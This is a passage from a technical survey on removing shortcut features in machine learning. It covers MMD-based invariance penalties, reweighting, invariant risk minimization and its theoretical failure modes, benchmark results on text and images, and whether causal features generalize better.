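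**If the causal graph has selection but no confounding, f(X) is independent of Z given Y, under an extra condition.** Suppose a site deletes reviews that are both negative and unhelpful. The remaining negative reviews are better written than average, but this association between quality and sentiment disappears among reviews with equally many votes. The extra condition is that the association between Y and Z is "purely spurious", meaning that once X⊥ and Z are known, the rest of the text carries no information about Y. The condition fails if enthusiastic reviewers write longer reviews and readers find length helpful. A short review then has to be better written to get as many votes as a long one, so quality is again associated with sentiment among reviews with equally many votes.

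When Z is a protected attribute, the plain and conditional requirements match the fairness criteria of demographic parity and equalized odds, respectively. A later section covers both criteria.

### The penalty

To enforce either requirement, Veitch and colleagues penalize the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It is the largest difference between two groups in the average of any function ω from a chosen class:

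MMD = max over ω: E[ω(f(X)) | Z = 0] − E[ω(f(X)) | Z = 1]

If the class contained only ω(a) = a, the MMD would compare the groups' average predictions. A richer class also detects differences in spread and shape. The usual choice is a class built from a kernel k(a, b), a measure of similarity that equals 1 when a = b and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is then easy to compute:

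MMD² = (average k within group 0) + (average k within group 1) − 2 × (average k between the groups)

For example, let k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²), and suppose every prediction is 0.2 in one group and 0.8 in the other. The between-group similarity is exp(−0.36) = 0.70, so MMD² = 1 + 1 − 1.40 = 0.60. Two groups with identical distributions have an MMD of zero.

Training minimizes the usual loss plus λ times the penalty, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The marginal penalty compares all cases with Z = 0 to all cases with Z = 1. The conditional penalty makes that comparison separately for Y = 0 and Y = 1 and adds the two distances.

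The wrong penalty can make a model less accurate. Suppose that the two values of Z are equally common, and that Y = 1 for 80% of cases with Z = 1 and 20% of cases with Z = 0. A perfect predictor always outputs Y. It meets the conditional requirement because its output is constant among cases with the same label. It fails the marginal requirement because it outputs 1 for 80% of cases with Z = 1 but only 20% of cases with Z = 0. Any predictor that equalizes those rates gets at least 30% of cases wrong.

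In an anti-causal task, the marginal requirement also conflicts with invariance. Suppose an invariant predictor outputs 1 for a share a of cases with Y = 1 and a share b of cases with Y = 0. These shares are the same for both values of Z, so the rates of positive predictions in the two groups are 0.8a + 0.2b and 0.2a + 0.8b. The rates are equal only if a = b, in which case the predictor is useless because its output doesn't depend on Y. A model under a strong marginal penalty must either stop predicting Y or use Z to offset the difference between the groups, which makes it more sensitive to Z.

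### Transfer to new domains

Veitch and colleagues also prove a theorem about new domains. Among all counterfactually invariant predictors, the one with the lowest expected loss in the training domain also has the lowest expected loss in the new domain. The loss must be squared error or cross-entropy. Both domains must have the same causal graph and the same P(Y), and may differ only in the distribution of the confounder or in the rule for selecting cases. One of these conditions must also hold:

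- The graph is anti-causal.
- The graph is causal, with selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
- The graph is causal, with confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the effects add up: Y = g(X⊥) + h(U) + noise, where U is the confounder.

In the anti-causal case, the best invariant predictor is the average of Y given X⊥. It follows by Bayes' rule from P(X⊥ | Y) and P(Y), neither of which changes between domains. The third condition requires additivity because, without it, good writing might matter more to book buyers than to clothes buyers. The relationship between X⊥ and Y would then depend on the mix of products, and the training data would not show what it is in other domains.

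The best invariant predictor is not always the best predictor. If a phrase appears only in reviews of good comedies, it indicates a high rating in every domain, but an invariant predictor cannot use it because genre affects whether it appears. A further theorem shows that if the association is purely spurious and every value of Z occurs with at least two values of Y, the best invariant predictor also has the smallest worst-case loss over all the domains that the first theorem allows.

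### Experiments on text

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT, a pretrained language model, which they fine-tuned for each task. The first task was to predict whether Amazon clothing reviews were positive. They attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", and chose reviews so that the suffix matched the label in 30% of cases. Swapping the suffixes gave exact counterfactuals. This task is anti-causal, so the conditional penalty is the right one. It cut the share of predictions that changed after a swap to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% for the best model with the marginal penalty.

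They then used real sentiment as Z, with the star rating as a proxy. The causal task was to predict helpfulness, and the anti-causal task was to predict whether the product had the category tag "Clothing". For the stress test, they swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the graph made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. The marginal penalty made the anti-causal model more sensitive, which is consistent with the argument about the 80% and 20% groups.

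In training, the label matched sentiment in 30% of cases. As this share rose in the test data, models without a penalty lost accuracy quickly, and at 80% the helpfulness model did worse than chance. The matching penalty gave the best accuracy in the worst domain, but somewhat lower accuracy on data like the training data. The researchers created the association in the helpfulness data by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews, so the helpfulness results concern artificial confounding.

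MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, has a naturally occurring shortcut. The task is to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither, and negation words such as "not" are unusually common in contradictions. The annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, so the task is anti-causal. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation and slightly reduced overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not help.

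Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extended the analysis to several irrelevant features at once. They proved that no single independence requirement is valid for every relationship between such features and the label. In one experiment, a model classified photographs of toys whose lighting was correlated with their category, and each domain contained different toys:

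| Penalized dependence on lighting | Accuracy in a new domain |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 65.5% |
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each domain | 76.2% |
| Within each category | 79.7% |
| Within each category and domain | 85.4% |

The graph that Kaur and colleagues use implies only the last requirement. Even the wrong penalties helped at their best settings, but accuracy fell below 40% when a wrong penalty was too strong. They chose the settings using validation data that resembled the test domain, which a developer would not have for an unknown domain. They also show that one generally cannot tell from data alone whether an association comes from causation, confounding or selection, so somebody has to supply that knowledge.

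### Reweighting before penalizing

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, remove the conflict between accuracy and the marginal penalty by reweighting the data. They study anti-causal tasks in which the training data include an auxiliary label for Z, such as the background of a photograph, that may be missing later. They assume that the input contains enough information to recover exactly the features through which Y affects it. Their method has three steps:

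1. Give each training example the weight P(y)P(z)/P(y, z). In the earlier example, the common combinations of Y and Z get a weight of 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 and the rare ones 0.25/0.1 = 2.5, so all four combinations count equally.
2. Minimize the weighted loss plus a multiple of the weighted MMD² between the network's internal representations of cases with Z = 0 and cases with Z = 1.
3. To choose the penalty's settings, discard any model whose MMD on held-out data differs significantly from zero, then take the most accurate of the rest.

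Y and Z are independent in the weighted data, so a perfect predictor now meets the marginal requirement. With unlimited data, the weights alone would remove the shortcut. In small samples, a few rare examples carry large weights and make the results unstable. The penalty counteracts this instability.

Makar and colleagues' sample-efficiency result explains how, for linear models. Let Δ be the difference between the average inputs of the two Z groups. Keeping the MMD below τ limits the model's weights in the direction of Δ to at most τ/‖Δ‖, so the model has less freedom to fit noise. A standard measure of that freedom is Rademacher complexity, which is how well a class of models can fit random labels. With n examples and weights of total size at most A, its upper bounds are:

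- without the MMD penalty: A√(B₁² + B₂²) / √n
- with the MMD penalty: (A·B₁ + τB₂/‖Δ‖) / √n

B₂ is the largest size of the inputs along Δ, and B₁ is their largest size in the other directions. If B₁ = 1, B₂ = 2 and τ = 0, the bound falls from 2.24A/√n to A/√n, so a fifth as many examples give the same bound. Actual errors need not shrink in proportion, because these are upper bounds. The penalty does not rule out the best predictor for the weighted data, because that predictor does not use Z.

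The result implies that the penalty can help even when the training data contain no shortcut. Makar and colleagues confirmed this with photographs of water birds and land birds. When bird type and background were unrelated in training, models with the marginal penalty still outperformed models without it.

They also trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, using a sample in which 90% of the women and 10% of the men had the disease. They report the AUC on test data with the same association and on test data where sex and pneumonia were unrelated:

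| Training method | AUC, same association | AUC, no association |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional penalty only | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The conditional penalty is also correct for this graph, but it did worse than the combined method. Makar and colleagues suspect that dividing each training batch by both Y and Z leaves too few examples to estimate the distances well. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024, which would reduce this problem.

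### Independence without invariance

A predictor can meet the observable requirements and still depend heavily on Z. Suppose half of the reviews in each genre are long, whatever their star rating, and genre does not affect length. A model that outputs "positive" for long reviews of comedies and short reviews of romances, and "negative" for the rest, gives half of each genre a positive prediction. Its predictions are independent of genre, both overall and given the rating, but changing a review's genre would always reverse its prediction.

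Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that this problem is general, because no set of independence conditions limits how often predictions would change if Z changed. The experiments of Veitch and colleagues are still encouraging, since the networks that met the right requirement did respond less to edits, but the theorem means that this result can't be assumed to hold for other networks or edits.

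Fawkes and Evans also show that when all variables are discrete, the only exactly invariant predictors in almost all causal models are those that use only inputs that Z does not affect. Exceptions require exact coincidences, such as two effects that cancel. If Z affects every input, only a constant prediction is invariant.

*Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2022) gives an independence condition that does guarantee a weaker form of invariance, in which the distribution of predictions stays the same but individual predictions may change. The guarantee requires a known causal graph and an untestable assumption that the observed variables determine the unobserved noise behind them. In the two settings of Veitch and colleagues, the method performed about as well as the MMD penalties.

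Quinzan and colleagues also found that more invariance usually meant less accuracy, and they argue that data cannot determine the right balance. They suggest deciding how much accuracy to give up, for example 5%, and using the strongest penalty within that limit. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for invariant risk minimization, the subject of the next section.

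If counterfactual inputs are available, a model can also be penalized directly for changes in its prediction. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses generated images to penalize a model when its prediction of a cause changes after an intervention on the effect. This method doesn't use independence as a substitute for invariance, but it relies on the images and the assumed graph being correct. A later section covers training on edited examples.

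### Knowing what to penalize

Someone must identify Z before using any of these penalties, and the MMD penalties also need a label or proxy for Z in the training data. Some features are easy to measure, such as response length, which a later section discusses for reward models. Others take manual work. In *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021) marked words by hand as causal ("boring") or spurious ("Spielberg") and penalized the classifier's weights on the spurious words more heavily. Their best model was 12% more accurate on reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment.

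Penalizing weights is riskier when nobody knows which features are shortcuts. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyses linear models in which some causal features are mixed with shortcuts. A penalty on squared weights shrinks the weights on both the shortcuts and those causal features. A penalty on absolute weights can be worse, because it may keep a shortcut and drop a causal feature that is perfectly correlated with it.

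When Z is known and labelled, any penalty should have to beat the simple alternative of rebalancing the data. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks on images in which a shortcut matched the diagnosis 95% of the time, then tested them on data with the association reversed. On chest X-rays with sex as the shortcut, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.46. Repeating examples of the rare combinations raised it to 0.84, and adding a penalty on statistical dependence raised it only to 0.85. The penalty helped more on retinal scans with an artificial image filter as the shortcut, where the same three methods scored 0.74, 0.90 and 0.98.

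Müller and Berens also tried an MMD penalty, which on its own reached only 0.49 on the chest X-rays. Their penalty compared two parts of the network's representation, one for the diagnosis and one for the shortcut. A small MMD between the two parts does not show that they are independent, because two identical copies of a variable have an MMD of zero even though each completely determines the other. The result is little evidence about the penalties of Veitch and colleagues or Makar and colleagues, which compare cases with different values of Z.

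## Learning relationships that hold across environments

The penalties in the previous section require someone to know which feature is irrelevant and record it for each training example. Using data from several environments can avoid this requirement. An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital or a year. If a relationship between the inputs and the label is strong in some environments and weak in others, a training method can discard it even if no one knows what it represents.

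### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction in 2016. It relies on the principle of independent mechanisms, under which interventions on other variables do not change the equation Y := f(direct causes, noise). The distribution of Y given all its direct causes is then the same in every environment.

The method uses this property to search for the causes. For each subset of the measured variables, the analyst fits a regression in each environment and tests whether the errors have the same distribution across environments. The estimated causes are the variables that appear in every subset that passes. This rule is cautious, because it identifies no causes if two passing subsets have no variables in common.

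Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example with one cause and one effect of Y:

- X₁ := noise with variance σ²
- Y := X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

Suppose that σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The regression coefficients are then:

| Inputs | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
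| Both | 0.09 for X₁, 0.91 for X₂ | 0.05 for X₁, 0.95 for X₂ |

ERM puts most of the weight on X₂, which tracks Y closely in both environments. If the equation for X₂ later changes, the predictions can be wrong by any amount. Only the regression on the cause X₁ has the same coefficient in both environments.

Invariant causal prediction would reject even that regression, because its errors have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Searching through subsets of variables also becomes slow, since 20 variables have over a million subsets. The method makes little sense for images, because individual pixels do not cause the label.

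### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to avoid these problems. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, the objective is:

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower Rᵉ

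This is a two-level problem. The inner level finds the best classifier for a given representation in each environment separately. The outer level searches for representations on which the same classifier is best in every environment, and selects the one with the lowest total loss. For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint means that cases with the same features must have the same average label in every environment. The noise around that average may differ, so X₁ satisfies the constraint in the example above.

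The IRM constraint does not suit the two-hospital example, where the stable quantity is P(W | Y). A note containing "heroin" is more likely to be positive at the hospital with more drug abuse, so IRM would treat the word as unstable, even though the classifier should use it. Resampling the notes so that both hospitals have the same share of positives solves this problem.

The two-level problem is hard to solve, because each step of the outer search requires solving the inner problem in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1:

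minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

- **Rᵉ(Φ)** is the average loss in environment e. Φ is now the whole model and outputs the prediction itself. With λ = 0, only these terms remain and the method is ERM.
- **w** is a single number that multiplies every prediction. It stays at 1 and training never changes it.
- **The derivative** measures how the loss in environment e would change if all predictions were slightly larger. It is zero if rescaling the predictions cannot improve them there.
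- **The square** makes the penalty positive whether the predictions are too large or too small.
- **λ** sets how much accuracy on the training data to trade for a smaller penalty.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on handwritten digits, which they labelled and coloured as follows:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 0.25. A perfect reader of digits is now right 75% of the time.
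3. Choose a colour that matches the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but swap it with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

A classifier that uses only colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% of the time in the test environment.

The penalty detects a model's reliance on colour because the correlation between colour and label differs between environments, at 0.6 in the first and 0.8 in the second. If the labels, colours and digit classes are coded as +1 and −1 and the loss is half the squared error, the derivative in an environment is the average of (Φ − Y)·Φ. For a model that predicts c times the colour, this equals c(c − r), where r is the correlation between colour and label in that environment. Both derivatives are therefore zero only when c = 0. At c = 0.7, midway between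 the two correlations, the derivatives are 0.07 and −0.07, and the total penalty, the sum of their squares, is 0.0098. The digit class has a correlation of 0.5 with the label in both environments, so a model that predicts 0.5 times the digit class has a penalty of zero.

The colour model has the lower total loss, 0.51 against 0.75, so the digit model has the lower penalised loss only if the penalty weight λ exceeds about 24. With a weaker penalty, training would still favour the colour shortcut.

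The measured accuracies were:

| Training method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 came within about six points of a network that never saw the colours. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, and ERM's arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings and squared error, IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM on test loss. But the IRMv1 model that did best on the training environments did worse on the test than always predicting zero.

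The result also depends on how the colours vary. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on a variant with two colours per label and found IRM no better than ERM. It tested four environments with a fixed colour for each label, and two environments that mixed each label's colours 60:40 and 40:60. If the labels never shared a colour, colour predicted the label perfectly in every environment, so the IRM objective did not penalise using it.

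### What the gradient penalty misses

IRM requires the average label to match across environments for every value of the features. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictor's output by a single factor would lower the loss in any environment. Kamath and colleagues show that this weaker check can accept predictors that are not invariant, even with unlimited data.

They reduce the coloured digits to two binary inputs, digit class and colour. In their example, labels flip with probability 0.1, so the digit is now the stronger signal. Colours swap with probability 0.2 and 0.25 in training and 0.9 in the test. The losses, again half the squared error, are:

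| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, rescaling check only | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The last predictor depends on colour even more than the ERM predictor does, but it passes the check because its errors' contributions to the derivative add up to zero. In the first environment, when digit and colour both indicate +1, it is overconfident, predicting 0.956 when the average label is 0.946. When the digit indicates +1 and the colour −1, it is underconfident, predicting 0.294 when the average is 0.385. In the test environment, images on which digit and colour agree are equally likely to have either label, so a prediction of 0.956 is badly wrong.

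Adding training environments would not help if each one swaps colours less than 28% of the time, because the predictor still passes and training still selects it. Raising λ worsens the result, since it moves the solution from the ERM predictor towards this one. This harms only the predictor's confidence, because all three predictors classify by the digit and have the same accuracy.

When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with these probabilities, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1 did more clearly worse than ERM in a network that processed shape and colour separately, a setup closer to the two-input problem.

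Sampling noise causes the opposite problem. In a finite sample, even a stable relationship differs slightly between environments, so an exact constraint can rule out every useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues changed the probabilities in a solvable three-environment problem by at most 0.005, and the strict rescaling check then selected only the zero predictor. A finite λ tolerates this noise, but they know of no principled way to choose it.

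Even with the full constraint, IRM can select the wrong predictor. If two features are stable, IRM selects the one with the lower training loss, which may have the higher loss in a new environment. Kamath and colleagues construct such a case, though its losses differ by at most 0.03.

### How many environments are enough

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which the label produces two groups of features. The invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment. The environmental features are also associated with the label, but their averages and spread vary between environments. The input is a function of both groups, and both can in principle be recovered from it.

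If that function is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more training environments than environmental features, apart from degenerate cases. With fewer environments, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects a predictor that relies on shortcuts.

For example, suppose two shortcuts have equal noise. Among positive cases, they average 2 and 1 in environment A, and 1 and 2 in environment B. Among negative cases, the signs reverse. Each shortcut is unstable, but in both environments their sum averages 3 among positive cases and -3 among negative cases. The sum looks invariant because the best classifier on it is the same in A and B, although both shortcuts could reverse elsewhere. A third environment in which both shortcuts average 1 among positive cases would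 reveal the problem, because their sum would average 2 instead of 3.

Two environments can be enough for the coloured digits, which contain one shortcut. The clinical notes come from only two hospitals, which may be too few because house style covers headings, abbreviations and much else. For 100 inputs and a representation with 10 dimensions, Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem requires about 100 environments. The condition of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires more than 90 if the other 90 dimensions are environmental.

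In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can nearly satisfy IRMv1's objective and still fail. They construct it in three steps:

1. Draw a ball around the average environmental features of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain almost all of the cases.
2. Inside the balls, predict from the invariant features only.
3. Outside the balls, predict like ERM, from all features.

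The penalty is tiny because almost no training cases lie outside the balls. With 100 environmental features and balls whose radius is 1.4 times the typical distance from the centre, fewer than four training cases in a million lie outside. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly every case lies outside, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the shortcuts reverse strongly enough in that environment, the predictor gets more than about 97% of cases wrong.

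The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training a network would find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction works by memorizing training environments that hardly overlap with the new one. The construction would not apply if the new environment contained the same kinds of cases in different proportions, as in the coloured-digits test.

Counting environments leaves out how much they differ. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this with a number γ, which is larger when the environments shift the shortcuts further apart. They analyse a linear model with d features, of which k dimensions are invariant, and assume that the environments vary in every shortcut direction. The number of examples needed per environment is then proportional to:

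k(d − k) / (number of environments × γ²)

Doubling the number of environments halves the data needed from each, so the total stays the same, while doubling γ cuts the total to a quarter. If the shortcuts' relationship with the label is the same in every environment, the invariant features can't be identified with any amount of data. Varying all d − k shortcut directions requires at least d − k + 1 environments, which agrees with the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues. In simulations with 20 features, the method identified 20% of the invariant features when γ was 0.1 and 100% when γ was 0.6.

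Zhou and colleagues also show that even with enough data, finding the solution may take too much computation in practice. They construct problems that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate number of examples. Any fast algorithm for these problems could also find a few relevant variables among many in a setting where they assume this is intractable. The result depends on that assumption and covers only the worst cases. In simulations designed to contain many misleading features, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search.

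As a practical check, Zhou and colleagues suggest computing each learned feature's correlation with the label in every environment, then finding the range of these correlations for each feature. If the median range across features is small, they recommend collecting data from more varied sources before collecting more from similar ones.

### Benchmarks with natural environments

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, published DomainBed, a benchmark that compares training methods by their accuracy in a domain held out from training. According to Kamath and colleagues' summary of the result, ERM with then-current networks and data augmentation matched the state of the art. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that the choice of λ was often critical for IRM.

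*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work on text. IRM showed no consistent advantage on WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of naturally occurring shifts. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested IRM on MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs with the negation shortcut. IRM brought little benefit when they treated the dataset's genres as environments, but it did better when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

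These results are compatible with the theory. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that under covariate shift, where P(Y | X) is the same in every environment, IRM and ERM reach the same solution with unlimited data and need similar amounts of data to approach it. Many human-labeled datasets may fit this case, because annotators assign the label by looking at the input.

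When a confounder or an effect of the label creates the shortcut, empirical risk minimization (ERM) remains biased even with unlimited data. In the linear and polynomial models that Ahuja and colleagues study, invariant risk minimization (IRM) can come close to the right predictor, given enough environments. Their experiments agreed with this. IRM did much better than ERM on three of the four versions of the coloured digits, and neither method was clearly better on the fourth, which had covariate shift.

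Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM's performance can fall sharply when the spurious correlation with the label is strong.

### Nine text settings

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRMv1 on three text tasks (whether readers found a book review helpful, the topic of a news article, and whether a film plot is a thriller or a romance) and created a shortcut in each task in three ways:

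- **Effect of the label.** They inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the". It matched the label in 70% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- **Confounding.** A hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported this variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
- **Selection.** They inserted nothing, but chose texts so that an existing feature, either star rating or length, matched the label in 70% or 90% of cases.

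In the test data, they reversed the shortcut completely. IRM beat ERM in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points:

| Source of shortcut | Book reviews, ERM → IRM | News, ERM → IRM | Film plots, ERM → IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

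On data like the training data, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM.

The design suited IRM in several ways. One known shortcut changed in strength across environments while the useful signal stayed the same. The classes were balanced, which avoided the conflict in the "heroin" example. The shortcut's complete reversal penalized reliance on it as heavily as possible. IRM's advantage disappeared as the difference between the two training environments shrank to zero.

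The model was also simple. They froze DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and trained only a linear classifier on the 768 numbers it produces for each text. A linear classifier can't apply one rule inside a set of balls and another outside, so the nonlinear failure that Rosenfeld and colleagues described could hardly arise here, though it might in a fully trained network, which is more flexible.

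Grunenwald and colleagues also chose λ by accuracy on data with the reversed shortcut, which a developer would not have. In all 12 confounding settings of their search over λ, ERM scored higher than every version of IRM. With 20% label noise in the news task, for example, ERM scored 81.4% and IRM at most 78.3%. These figures conflict with the main results, so the gains under confounding are the least certain.

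### More natural shortcuts

Two further experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues used shortcuts with real-world meaning. The first used Bias in Bios, a dataset of biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. The classifier had to distinguish a mostly male profession from a mostly female one. The researchers resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other and 0% in the test environment. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels, because the text otherwise predicted the profession too well for gender to be a useful shortcut.

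Across ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions (28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (58.4% to 85.3%), probably because gender is more useful to a classifier when the work is similar. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM reached only 47.1%, which is below chance.

The second experiment placed actors' names in film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive reviews and Adam Sandler usually in negative ones. The names agreed with the label in 100% and 85% of cases in the two training environments. The researchers tested each review in its original form, with the matching actor and with the misleading one:

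| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy lost with the misleading actor |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 18.6 points |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 14.6 points |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 4.9 points |

The average drop of 4.9 points in accuracy makes the strongest penalty look better than it was. The misleading name lowered accuracy by 14.8 points on negative reviews but raised it by 5.1 points on positive ones, where the classifier had learned to use the name in the wrong direction.

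In both experiments the researchers used labels for a known shortcut to build the environments, so the tests do not show that IRM can find an unknown shortcut in environments that arise naturally. Other methods can use such labels directly. Group DRO, for example, minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group, such as water birds photographed on land. Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on photographs of birds and of celebrities' faces, each with a strong and a weak shortcut. When the shortcut was strong, accuracy in the worst group of bird photographs was 68% with ERM, 74% with IRM and 79% with group DRO. Group DRO also had the highest average score in the other three comparisons, although it led IRM by only one point when the shortcut was weak.

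## Do causal features predict better in new domains?

Invariant risk minimization looks for stable features automatically. When the inputs are named variables, such as age and education, an analyst can instead choose the causes of the label by hand and train an ordinary model on them. A theorem supports this approach, but in a test on 16 datasets, models that used every available feature predicted better than models that used only the causes.

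### The worst-case guarantee

Suppose that Y := f(direct causes) + noise, where the noise is independent of the causes, and that the model has access to every direct cause. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) states the known result that f then has the smallest worst-case squared error of any predictor, including predictors that use other features. The worst case is taken over all environments that interventions on the inputs, however large, could create without changing this equation.

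Take the previous section's example, in which Y := X₁ + noise and X₂ := Y + noise, and let X₁ and both noises have a variance of 1. The best predictor from the cause alone is X₁, and the best predictor from both inputs is (X₁ + X₂)/2. If a new environment adds a constant to X₂, their squared errors are:

| Constant added to X₂ | Cause only | Both inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
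| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 25.5 |

The first predictor's error stays at 1 because no intervention on the inputs changes the noise in Y. No predictor can have a smaller worst-case error, because if somebody sets X₂ without regard to Y, then X₂ carries no information about Y and the lowest possible error is 1.

The guarantee covers only the worst case. In the example, using both inputs is better until the constant exceeds 1.4, which is about 0.8 standard deviations of X₂. In simulations by Nastl and Hardt (2024, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*), causal features likewise gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift.

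The guarantee also fails when a cause is missing, because its influence becomes part of the noise, which can then differ between environments and depend on the measured causes.

### What robust agents must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that adapts to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of the process behind its data. In their setting, the agent observes some variables, knows which shift has occurred, and makes one decision, which does not affect the environment. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best achievable. Each shift is an intervention that fixes or transforms a variable without regard to the other variables, or a random mixture of such interventions.

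If the agent decides optimally under all these shifts, then in almost all such tasks its decisions alone determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects its utility. If the agent has some regret, its decisions determine an approximate model. When the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it.

The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes. In a simplified example, an agent scores a point for correctly guessing whether a patient is ill, and 80% of patients are. An intervention cures each patient with probability p, so the share who are ill falls to 0.8(1 − p). The best guess switches from "ill" to "healthy" when that share reaches 0.5, at p = 0.375. An observer who sees the switch at 0.375 can calculate that 80% of patients were ill before the intervention. Repeating this with everyone made to smoke, and then with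 nobody smoking, would show whether smoking affects the illness.

The theorem does not imply that a model should predict only from causes. In Richens and Everitt's example of supervised learning, the label causes the features, so a model restricted to causes would have no inputs. A doctor who understands a disease uses its symptoms, but gives them less weight on a ward where a treatment suppresses them. Selecting causal features instead gives one fixed predictor for every ward. The theorem also assumes that the agent succeeds under interventions on every variable in the environment, and Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts need less complete causal knowledge. A model that only has to work in a neighbouring state might need very little causal knowledge.

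### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested the simple rule directly. Their 16 tasks use tables of data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and each table has natural domains. In the diabetes task, for instance, the domains are racial groups. They sorted the features by consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. The diabetes data have 25 features:

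| Group | Rule | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (4) | Almost certainly affects the label, and the reverse is hard to argue | Sex, education, marital status, former smoking |
| Arguably causal (17, including those 4) | Plausibly affects the label, even if the label may also affect it | Obesity, diet, alcohol, exercise |
| Anti-causal (6) | The label almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, stroke, health insurance |

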